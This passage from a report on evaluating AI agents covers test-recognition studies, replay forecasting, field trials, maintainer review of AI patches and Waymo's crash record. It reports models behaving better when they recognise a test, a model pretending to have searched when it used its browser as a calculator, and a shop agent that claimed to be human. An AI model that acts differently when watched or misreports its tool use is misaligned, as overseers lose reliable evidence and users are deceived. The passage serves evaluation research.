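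Heidari and colleagues found that 0.17% to 6.1% of answers, depending on the model, appeared to mention being tested. Prompts with the strongest internal signal of test recognition were hardly more likely than others to produce such a statement. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted these statements at least as well.

How often a model's output mentions being tested varies widely with the model and the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covered 15 models, 11 of which stayed below 5% in every condition. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models.

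Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it is treating an audit as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), citing the system card, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

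By that definition, the 43% covers cases where recognising a test affected the model's choice, which is more worrying than a count of remarks about being tested. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A model could score 6 because suspecting a test led it to double-check a figure, or because it led the model to leave a customer's data alone, and only the second would make a conduct test misleading.

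### Changing behaviour

Researchers vary the cues that suggest a test to find out whether recognising one changes a model's behaviour. Fan and colleagues gave 17 models 313 forbidden requests, presented as part of a role-play meant to get past their safety training, under eight conditions. The table shows five of the conditions and four of the models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of safe responses and the second is the share in which the model's reasoning explicitly recognised a test.

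| Condition | Mistral Large | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 3% / 0% | 55% / 3% | 1% / 6% | 5% / 0% |
| Full details of the test | 78% / 74% | 100% / 94% | 34% / 80% | 10% / 1% |
| Background on safety tests and a prompt to consider whether this is one | 6% / 13% | 62% / 14% | 2% / 55% | 5% / 0% |
| The same, plus records of the last five test items | 92% / 97% | 93% / 55% | 7% / 92% | 23% / 0% |
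| The same records, plus a false statement that this is not a test | 72% / 6% | 74% / 11% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 0% |

Cues that a model is being tested can greatly change its safety score. Given full details of the test, Mistral Large went from almost never responding safely to doing so more than three quarters of the time. But recognising the test and responding safely often did not go together. Given the records of earlier items, DeepSeek-R1 recognised the test 92% of the time but responded safely only 7% of the time. Llama's safe responses rose from 5% to 23%, although it never mentioned a test.

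The bottom row weakens Fan and colleagues' conclusion that recognition drives the safer behaviour. The false statement cut Mistral Large's spoken recognition from 97% to 6%, but its safe responses fell only from 92% to 72%. The model may still have recognised the test silently, or copied refusals it saw in the records. Telling a model that it is in a safety test also hints at which answer the tester wants. The experiment therefore shows that evidence of a test changes behaviour, but not how much of the change comes from recognition. The models are also well over a year old.

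A model's belief about the purpose of a test may affect its behaviour more than whether it notices the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often prompt mentions of testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its limits. Some of that difference comes from the requests themselves, since the more alarming ones may prompt both suspicion and refusal. When Zhuang and Aranguri compared runs of the same request, a gap of 32 percentage points remained between the two kinds of suspicion.

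They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. Most of these changed how often the model complied, but the paper contradicts itself about which kind raised compliance, so these results can't establish the cause.

Another approach is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. To check that this works, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* used a model trained to add harmless type hints to its code during tests but not in real use. Because the researchers knew how the model behaved in real use, they could confirm that suppressing the signal during a test produced the same behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made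 the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

This is some of the strongest evidence that recognizing a test can make a real model's results look better than they should. It isn't conclusive, because suppressing a feature may change more than whether the model recognizes tests. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a study in which unrelated changes to a model's internal activity worked as well as those designed to suppress awareness.

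*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that when a reasoning model's output states that it is being tested, this has little effect on its behaviour. By contrast, Bharadwaj describes a study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which concluded that such statements inflate measured safety in newer open-weight models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found a significant effect on safety that varied between models. No general correction is therefore available, and testers have to measure the effect for each model.

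Findings about models that mention being tested are also weak evidence about models that recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints more often in tests. They then regenerated one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0% more often in test-like settings, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3%.

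### What a recognised test is worth

The problem has already stopped one outside assessment. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to issue an assessment of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursued the aims its developers intended. Heidari and colleagues report that Apollo's reason was that the model's outputs mentioned being tested often enough to make the results unreliable.

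Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was misaligned or whether recognising the tests had changed its behaviour. That was a reasonable judgment, because good behaviour in those tests could have come from a well-behaved model or from one that had detected that it was being tested.

The shop can calculate what a clean result would establish in the worst case, where the agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent completes 3,000 conduct tests without misbehaving but recognises 99% of them. Only the other 30 runs then show how it behaves at work. By the rule of three, they support only the claim that it misbehaves less than 10% of the time, whereas 3,000 unrecognised tests would have supported a limit of 0.1%. If the agent recognised just 27% of the tests, the remaining 2,190 would support a limit of about 0.14%. The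 loss of evidence is therefore small until a model recognises most of its tests, but GPT-5.2 could identify almost all of the tests in the first table when asked.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic for most models, because recognising a test often changed behaviour little in the experiments. A company that wants to rely on this has to show that it holds for its own model, for example by comparing the model's behaviour in versions of the same test that it does and doesn't recognise. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this property "evaluation invariance", and a model that has it can recognise a test without distorting the result.

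When a system recognises a test, bad results lose less of their value as evidence than good ones do. If the refund agent reads another customer's file in a test it has recognised, being watched did not stop it. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it believes the setting is fake. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can also mistake a real setting for a fake one. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

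A model that behaves well whenever it classifies a conversation as a test would also behave well for some real users, because real use can look like a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. But good behaviour in one conversation out of 19 would not protect the shop's customers. This overlap is reassuring only when the model labels real conversations as tests almost as often as it does actual tests, which requires better tests.

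### Making tests look like work

The simplest improvement is to remove the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning of the model that had classified the transcripts and found that it relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A shop's test requests may have other signs, such as customers called Test User, sequential order numbers, or a database with only six orders.

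*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. It also found that removing instructions to reflect on their situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. To test whether its agent respects customers' privacy, the shop should give the agent an ordinary reason to come across another customer's file, rather than leave one in an otherwise empty folder labeled "confidential".

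Testers can also measure how realistic a test is by mixing its transcripts with real ones and asking a model to pick out the tests, as Li and colleagues do for individual benchmarks. The goal is an AUROC near 0.5, which means the model does about as well as chance. That score shows only that this model can't tell the difference when asked in this way, so the tester should repeat the check whenever a more capable model replaces the one under test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores beside safety test results.

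### Replaying recorded use

Testers can avoid inventing a scenario by starting from a real conversation. OpenAI's researchers described a way to do this in 2025 and have since tested it on a large scale. They take a recorded conversation with an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then look for misconduct in the replies, and the researchers use its frequency to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

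Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misconduct for GPT-5.4, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use, and fixed these forecasts before looking at the rates after release. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

Replaying real conversations mostly solved the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. But that comparison used GPT-5.2's own earlier conversations, and before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that the original model still affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after up to nine of the latest messages were regenerated, so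 replays might seem less natural to a new model than they did to GPT-5.2.

The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 kinds of misconduct whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

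Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misconduct are far more common than others, and any method that identifies the common ones will score well. Against the harder baseline of assuming no change from the previous model, replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct in GPT-5.4 and was no better overall. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed substantially, which is where forecasts are most needed.

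The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. They have since fixed what they think was the main difference.

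Tools are a harder problem, because a replayed agent can't be allowed to send real money or delete real files. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers checked their forecasts after release only for ChatGPT conversations, so it is less clear how well replay predicts agents' behavior.

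Privacy limits who can use the method and what it covers. OpenAI excluded people who had not allowed it to use their data, along with business accounts, conversations with attachments, and traffic from other companies' software. The shop's agent would probably belong to that last group. Outsiders have no access to the logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss public conversations as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

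The shop could use its own logs to replay last year's refund conversations with each candidate model. It knows what the order database returned at the time and could replace the payment tool with one that only records the request. But if a new model asks for something the old one never looked up, the shop would have to reconstruct the answer. Each replay also covers only the next reply, so it would miss an agent that behaves well at first and starts inventing refunds after the customer has complained four times.

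Replaying past conversations can easily miss rare misconduct. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice would help, as with the importance sampling described earlier. But old conversations can't show what an agent will do with a new power. If the shop lets its agent issue store credit for the first time, no past conversation will contain a chance to misuse it.

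## Trials in real settings, and how well test scores predicted them

In a field trial, an agent, or a person using it, works with real customers, money or code while researchers record what happens. This shows how people respond to the agent's actions, which replaying old conversations can't do. Researchers can also check test scores against the results.

### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. If the developers had chosen, they might have used AI mainly on tasks that suited it, making it hard to separate the effect of the tools from differences between the tasks.

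Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, even though benchmark scores had suggested they would be faster. According to a later study (METR, 2026), the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and the slowdown surprised both METR's researchers and other experts.

That result applies to tools that are long out of date. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 software repositories. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones.

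| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

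Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose developers have ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15% of the developers' time. If they keep those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Unfinished tasks can cause a similar bias. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the finished tasks would understate how long work takes without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

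METR seems right to conclude that AI probably helped these developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value the tools, but it can't replace a measurement of how much faster they work, because METR's first trial showed that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

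One remedy is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes, or further trains, an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

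Everyone in the pilot could use AI and nobody could choose an easier task, so it avoided two of the problems that spoiled the earlier trial. But it covered only one task, with a result that a computer can time, so it was closer to a benchmark than to a normal working week. The 1.8 figure measures one model against another, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown from 2025. The eight hours include only people's active time, not the time the models ran by themselves.

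All three trials measure people working with AI, not the reliability of an agent working alone. Suppose a developer corrects all ten mistakes an agent makes and still finishes early. The trial would record a speed-up, even though ten mistakes by the same agent while paying refunds unsupervised would result in ten wrong payments.

For some risks, though, researchers need to study the person and the model together, because a model that can do no harm alone might still help a beginner do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) applied the randomised design to novices to study this kind of risk.

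### Agents left in charge

Anthropic has tested an agent in a job much like the refund agent's. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The model's instructions described it as the owner of the business.

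Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase of a trial in which an AI agent ran a shop, lists failures from the first phase, when the shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the shop began to make money, though it calls the results of the new hierarchy mixed. The boss may not have caused the improvement, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from other changes over the same period, which may have included employees growing tired of tricking the shop.

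Journalists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom were much harder on the same kind of agent. They persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the newsroom's vending machine, for which Andon Labs had handled the hardware and software, went bankrupt.

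Andon Labs has since put AI in charge of a store in San Francisco. In September 2026, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers and nothing useful on sale, and reported that the store was losing money fast. This is weaker evidence than the newsroom giveaway, because many shops run by people also fail, and a single visit can't show how much of the trouble the agent caused.

A benchmark with simulated customers would probably not have predicted the giveaways. In τ-bench, each simulated customer wants something specific, such as a changed booking. The employees and journalists could treat the shop as a game, compare notes with colleagues and try again the next day. A refund agent may meet both kinds of customer, so testing it only with the cooperative kind will make it look dependable even if it is gullible.

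The shop could measure how much this matters by giving the same 300 refund problems to simulated customers and to paid volunteers. If the agent wrongly pays 2% of the simulated customers and 9% of the volunteers, the simulation is too easy. The shop could then read the volunteers' conversations to see what the simulated customers never tried.

A trial of a single shop also can't show how much of the outcome was luck. In a later experiment, Project Deal, Anthropic reduced this problem by running four versions of a market at once. Agents bought and sold employees' belongings in a Slack channel without human approval or advice. Employees exchanged goods according to the deals made in only one version. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned a model to each participant's agent.

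Running copies of the market with the same people shows how much results vary, and assigning models at random separates the effect of the model from the skill of its owner. But all the participants were colleagues, who have less reason than strangers to cheat each other.

The live agents in *Agents of Chaos* had wider permissions, with access to email, files and outside contacts. Such access means that a failure like the libel described earlier can harm people who never agreed to take part. A benchmark that checks only the agent's final answer would miss that harm.

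### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software projects allow a more exact comparison between test scores and human judgment. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project and have to work with the code afterwards. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models released in 2024 and 2025.

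The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. This let METR measure how consistent maintainers' decisions are.

On average, the models' patches passed the automatic tests on 56% of issues, but maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21%. Part of that gap comes from strict or inconsistent reviewing, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. After adjusting for this, METR puts the gap at 24 percentage points instead of 35, which gives an adjusted merge rate of about 32%.

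The adjustment is based on a small number of patches. The 68% comes from 47 reviews, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals leave out. With that error included, the adjusted merge rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 38%, still far below 56%.

Differences in taste don't seem to explain the gap either. METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable, and counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level. By this easier standard, the models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

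Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. These faults differ greatly in severity, and the mix varied by model. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce a patch worth merging, but many more of its unsuccessful patches failed only on quality, an improvement that an average merge rate doesn't show.

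METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid fixes. Among 27 issues where a model's patch had failed the tests, maintainers found only one such case. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding of many faulty tests in the same benchmark, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and OpenAI had concentrated on the hardest tasks.

The comparison with people is uneven, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. A developer can usually revise a rejected patch, but each model had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems in the models' patches. In other ways the study favoured the models, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR had removed leftover debugging files.

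It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but when METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### A benchmark graded by maintainers' standards

A benchmark can grade code on qualities that maintainers care about but automatic tests may miss. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched one such benchmark, FrontierCode, in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

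Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also tests whether an agent can infer what a request leaves unsaid. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both.

Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task's instructions specify which features to leave out, how to treat unusual inputs and exactly how fast the program must run. An agent can do very well on such a task without having to guess what a user wants.

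Eight models took both FrontierCode 2.0 and the previous version, 1.1. The table shows five of them, each at its best reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

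The gap between the highest and lowest scores among the eight models was at most 11 points on the older version and 28 on the newer one, where SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. A company choosing between Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 on the older scores would have thought them nearly equal. Cognition changed the projects, task size and grading at once, so the scores don't show which change exposed the difference.

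In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. The score is the share of solutions that clear every blocker, multiplied by the average mark of those solutions, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the model's work maintainers would merge. If the solutions that cleared the blockers averaged full marks, they would make up 49.1% of the total, and if they averaged 80%, they would make up about 61%.

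Clearing the blockers isn't quite the same as being merged, either. For 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project had accepted, and Cognition's reviews of accepted code often found subtle problems. The benchmark may therefore be stricter than the maintainers were at the time. METR's reviewers likewise rejected nearly a third of the patches their projects had merged. A written standard is more consistent than a person's decision, but a person can object to a fault the criteria don't cover.

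### Why scores and results differ

Unstated requirements are probably the easiest of the causes to include in a test. No customer will tell the agent not to refund the same kettle twice, but the shop can add that requirement to its grading. FrontierCode shows that testers can do this at scale if they can spend 40 hours of an expert's time on each task.

The messy conditions of real work are harder to reproduce in a test. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, while an earlier and smaller METR review used changes that averaged over 500 lines. Larger changes can conflict with the rest of a project in more ways. Realistic work can also expose weaknesses that tidy tasks don't, as in Hong's test at Epoch AI, where no model met the standard for employees. But no trial described here varied the messiness alone, so we don't know how much it contributes to the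 gap between test scores and real-world results.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system. The journalists looked for ways to cheat the vending machine, and some of METR's developers took on different kinds of tasks once they had agents to help. A test built from last year's requests can't include behaviour that the agent provokes. For example, more customers would act upset once they heard that the shop's agent pays anyone who does.

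Checking takes time that benchmark scores leave out. Suppose doing a job by hand takes time *h*, checking the agent's work takes *c*, and the work is acceptable with probability *q*. If the person does the job from scratch whenever the work is unacceptable, the average time with the agent is

*c* + (1 − *q*)*h*

The agent saves time only if *c*, the time needed to check a patch, is less than *qh*, the chance that the patch is usable multiplied by the time needed to write the fix by hand. In METR's review, maintainers would have merged about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests. At that rate, checking a patch would have to take less than 37% of the time needed to write the fix. This limit is somewhat too strict, because a rejected patch can still be a useful start, but it shows how a model with a good benchmark score could slow down an expert.

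The same calculation applies to refunds. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time, and staff check every refund and redo the wrong ones, which takes four minutes each. If a check takes one minute, the average time per refund falls from four minutes to 1.2. But if staff have to reopen the order, the policy and the identity record, a check might also take four minutes, and the average would rise to 4.2. The agent's score is the same in both cases, so only a trial with staff would show whether it saves them work.

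### Limits of field trials

The developers in METR's trial had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own projects, so the results may not apply to beginners or to people working with unfamiliar code. Most customers of Anthropic's shop worked for Anthropic, which made the agent, so a shop selling to the public might face fewer pranks and more fraud.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. The newest model in METR's maintainer review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released more than five months before METR published the results. When METR reported its pilot with Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.2 was already available. If a trial runs long enough to be convincing, users may therefore have replaced the system by the time the results are published.

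The shop could run its own trial by randomly assigning each refund request to the agent or to staff. Someone who doesn't know who handled a request would then check the outcome. Suppose the agent and staff each handled 1,500 requests in a month, with error rates of 1% for the agent and 2% for staff. The difference of one percentage point would be just large enough to conclude that the agent makes fewer mistakes, because the margin of error would be 0.9 points.

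Checking the much lower error rate in the shop's trust claim would take nearly 16 months of trade. The shop would need about 47,000 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one error in 1,000 and two in 1,000.

Even a short trial can show the shop how far to trust its laboratory test, if it writes down the test's prediction before the trial begins. If the test predicts errors on 1% of requests and the trial finds 3%, the shop has a reason to distrust the next version's test score too. It can also read the unexpected failures and add similar cases to the test. But one comparison doesn't show that the real error rate will always be three times the predicted rate, and the next model may fail on requests that this one handled well.

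## Records and incidents from systems in use

Field trials end after weeks or months, but a system in use produces evidence for as long as it runs. Some failures appear only in use. If the refund agent mishandles one request in 100,000, a test of 3,000 requests will almost certainly miss the problem, but a supplier whose agents handle ten million requests a month will have about 100 such failures a month across its customers. People also find new purposes for an agent and check it less as they get used to it, which creates situations that no tester thought of.

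To calculate a failure rate from these records, evaluators need to detect every failure or know what share they detect. They also need to measure exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened.

### Detection and exposure

The shop knows its exposure, about 36,000 refund requests a year. Detecting failures is harder because customers report only some kinds. They will complain if they are refunded too little, but probably won't if they are refunded twice.

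Suppose customers' complaints reveal 18 wrong refunds in a year, an apparent failure rate of one in 2,000 requests, which is half the shop's limit of one in 1,000. Staff then check 600 closed requests, chosen at random, and find three wrong refunds. At that rate there were about 180 wrong refunds in the year, ten times as many as the complaints revealed. Because the sample contained only three failures, the true total could be anywhere from about 37 to 530, but even 37 is about twice the number found through complaints.

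The error rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If the agent takes five actions per request, 180 wrong refunds are 0.5% of requests but only 0.1% of actions, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either rate.

### Waymo's crash record

Public records of self-driving cars are much better than those of agents. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires companies like Waymo to report their crashes, including minor ones.

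Waymo compares its crashes with a baseline for human drivers, built from police records and mileage data for the same areas. The baseline covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and is weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
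|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had about 58, which is compatible with a true reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

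The two sets of data come from different sources, which is the most obvious objection to comparing them. People often don't report crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figure for serious injuries is more sensitive to missed cases. Waymo confirms those crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three missed cases would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%.

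Another objection is that the baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has the mileage figures needed to isolate sober, attentive drivers. This answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but less so for a careful driver deciding whether to take one. The baseline also includes older cars, though this is a smaller problem. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

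The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Remote staff sometimes advise the cars, so the record reflects the performance of both. The reduction also varied widely by crash type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo combines crashes from many versions of its software, which is the most important limitation for anyone applying its method to AI agents. Waymo says that separating the versions would leave too little data on each. The record is therefore strong evidence about its service over several years but weaker evidence about a recent update. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not this record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

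Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses a method published in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also lets anyone download the mileage and the list of crashes, so a critic who rejects one of the adjustments can redo the calculation without it.

### Why agents have no equivalent

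An agent's errors can be harder to detect than car crashes, which usually leave visible damage and involve someone outside the company. A wrong refund, for example, may leave a normal-looking record and a satisfied customer. No agency collects reports of wrong payments and deleted files the way NHTSA collects reports of minor crashes. Agents also have no common unit of exposure like the mile, since one run might book a restaurant and another might rewrite a program.

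Waymo develops the driving software, operates the cars and records what they hit, but the evidence about the refund agent is split between organisations. The model's developer sees the requests, the shop sees the payments, and only the customer knows whether the money arrived. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it can't reliably link separate requests from a business customer's software into one session. It also can't tell whether a financial trade Claude orders is real or simulated.

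### What usage data show about autonomy

Anthropic's study is one of the largest published measurements of agents in use. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, using complete sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 individual actions from other companies' software. A Claude model classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading most of it.

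In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust and ambition.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anyone who needs nine in ten tasks done correctly has good reason to give the agent less autonomy than that estimate suggests. Anthropic also warns that METR's estimate isn't directly comparable with its own measure of how much autonomy people give models.

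Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching for problems. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

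Among the actions from other companies' software, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real use. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about agents that do other work, such as paying refunds.

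Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, so companies can evidently measure how much their own products are used. To calculate a failure rate, they would also need to know which sessions ended badly, and a session may have ended badly without the user noticing.

### How companies limit the agents they use

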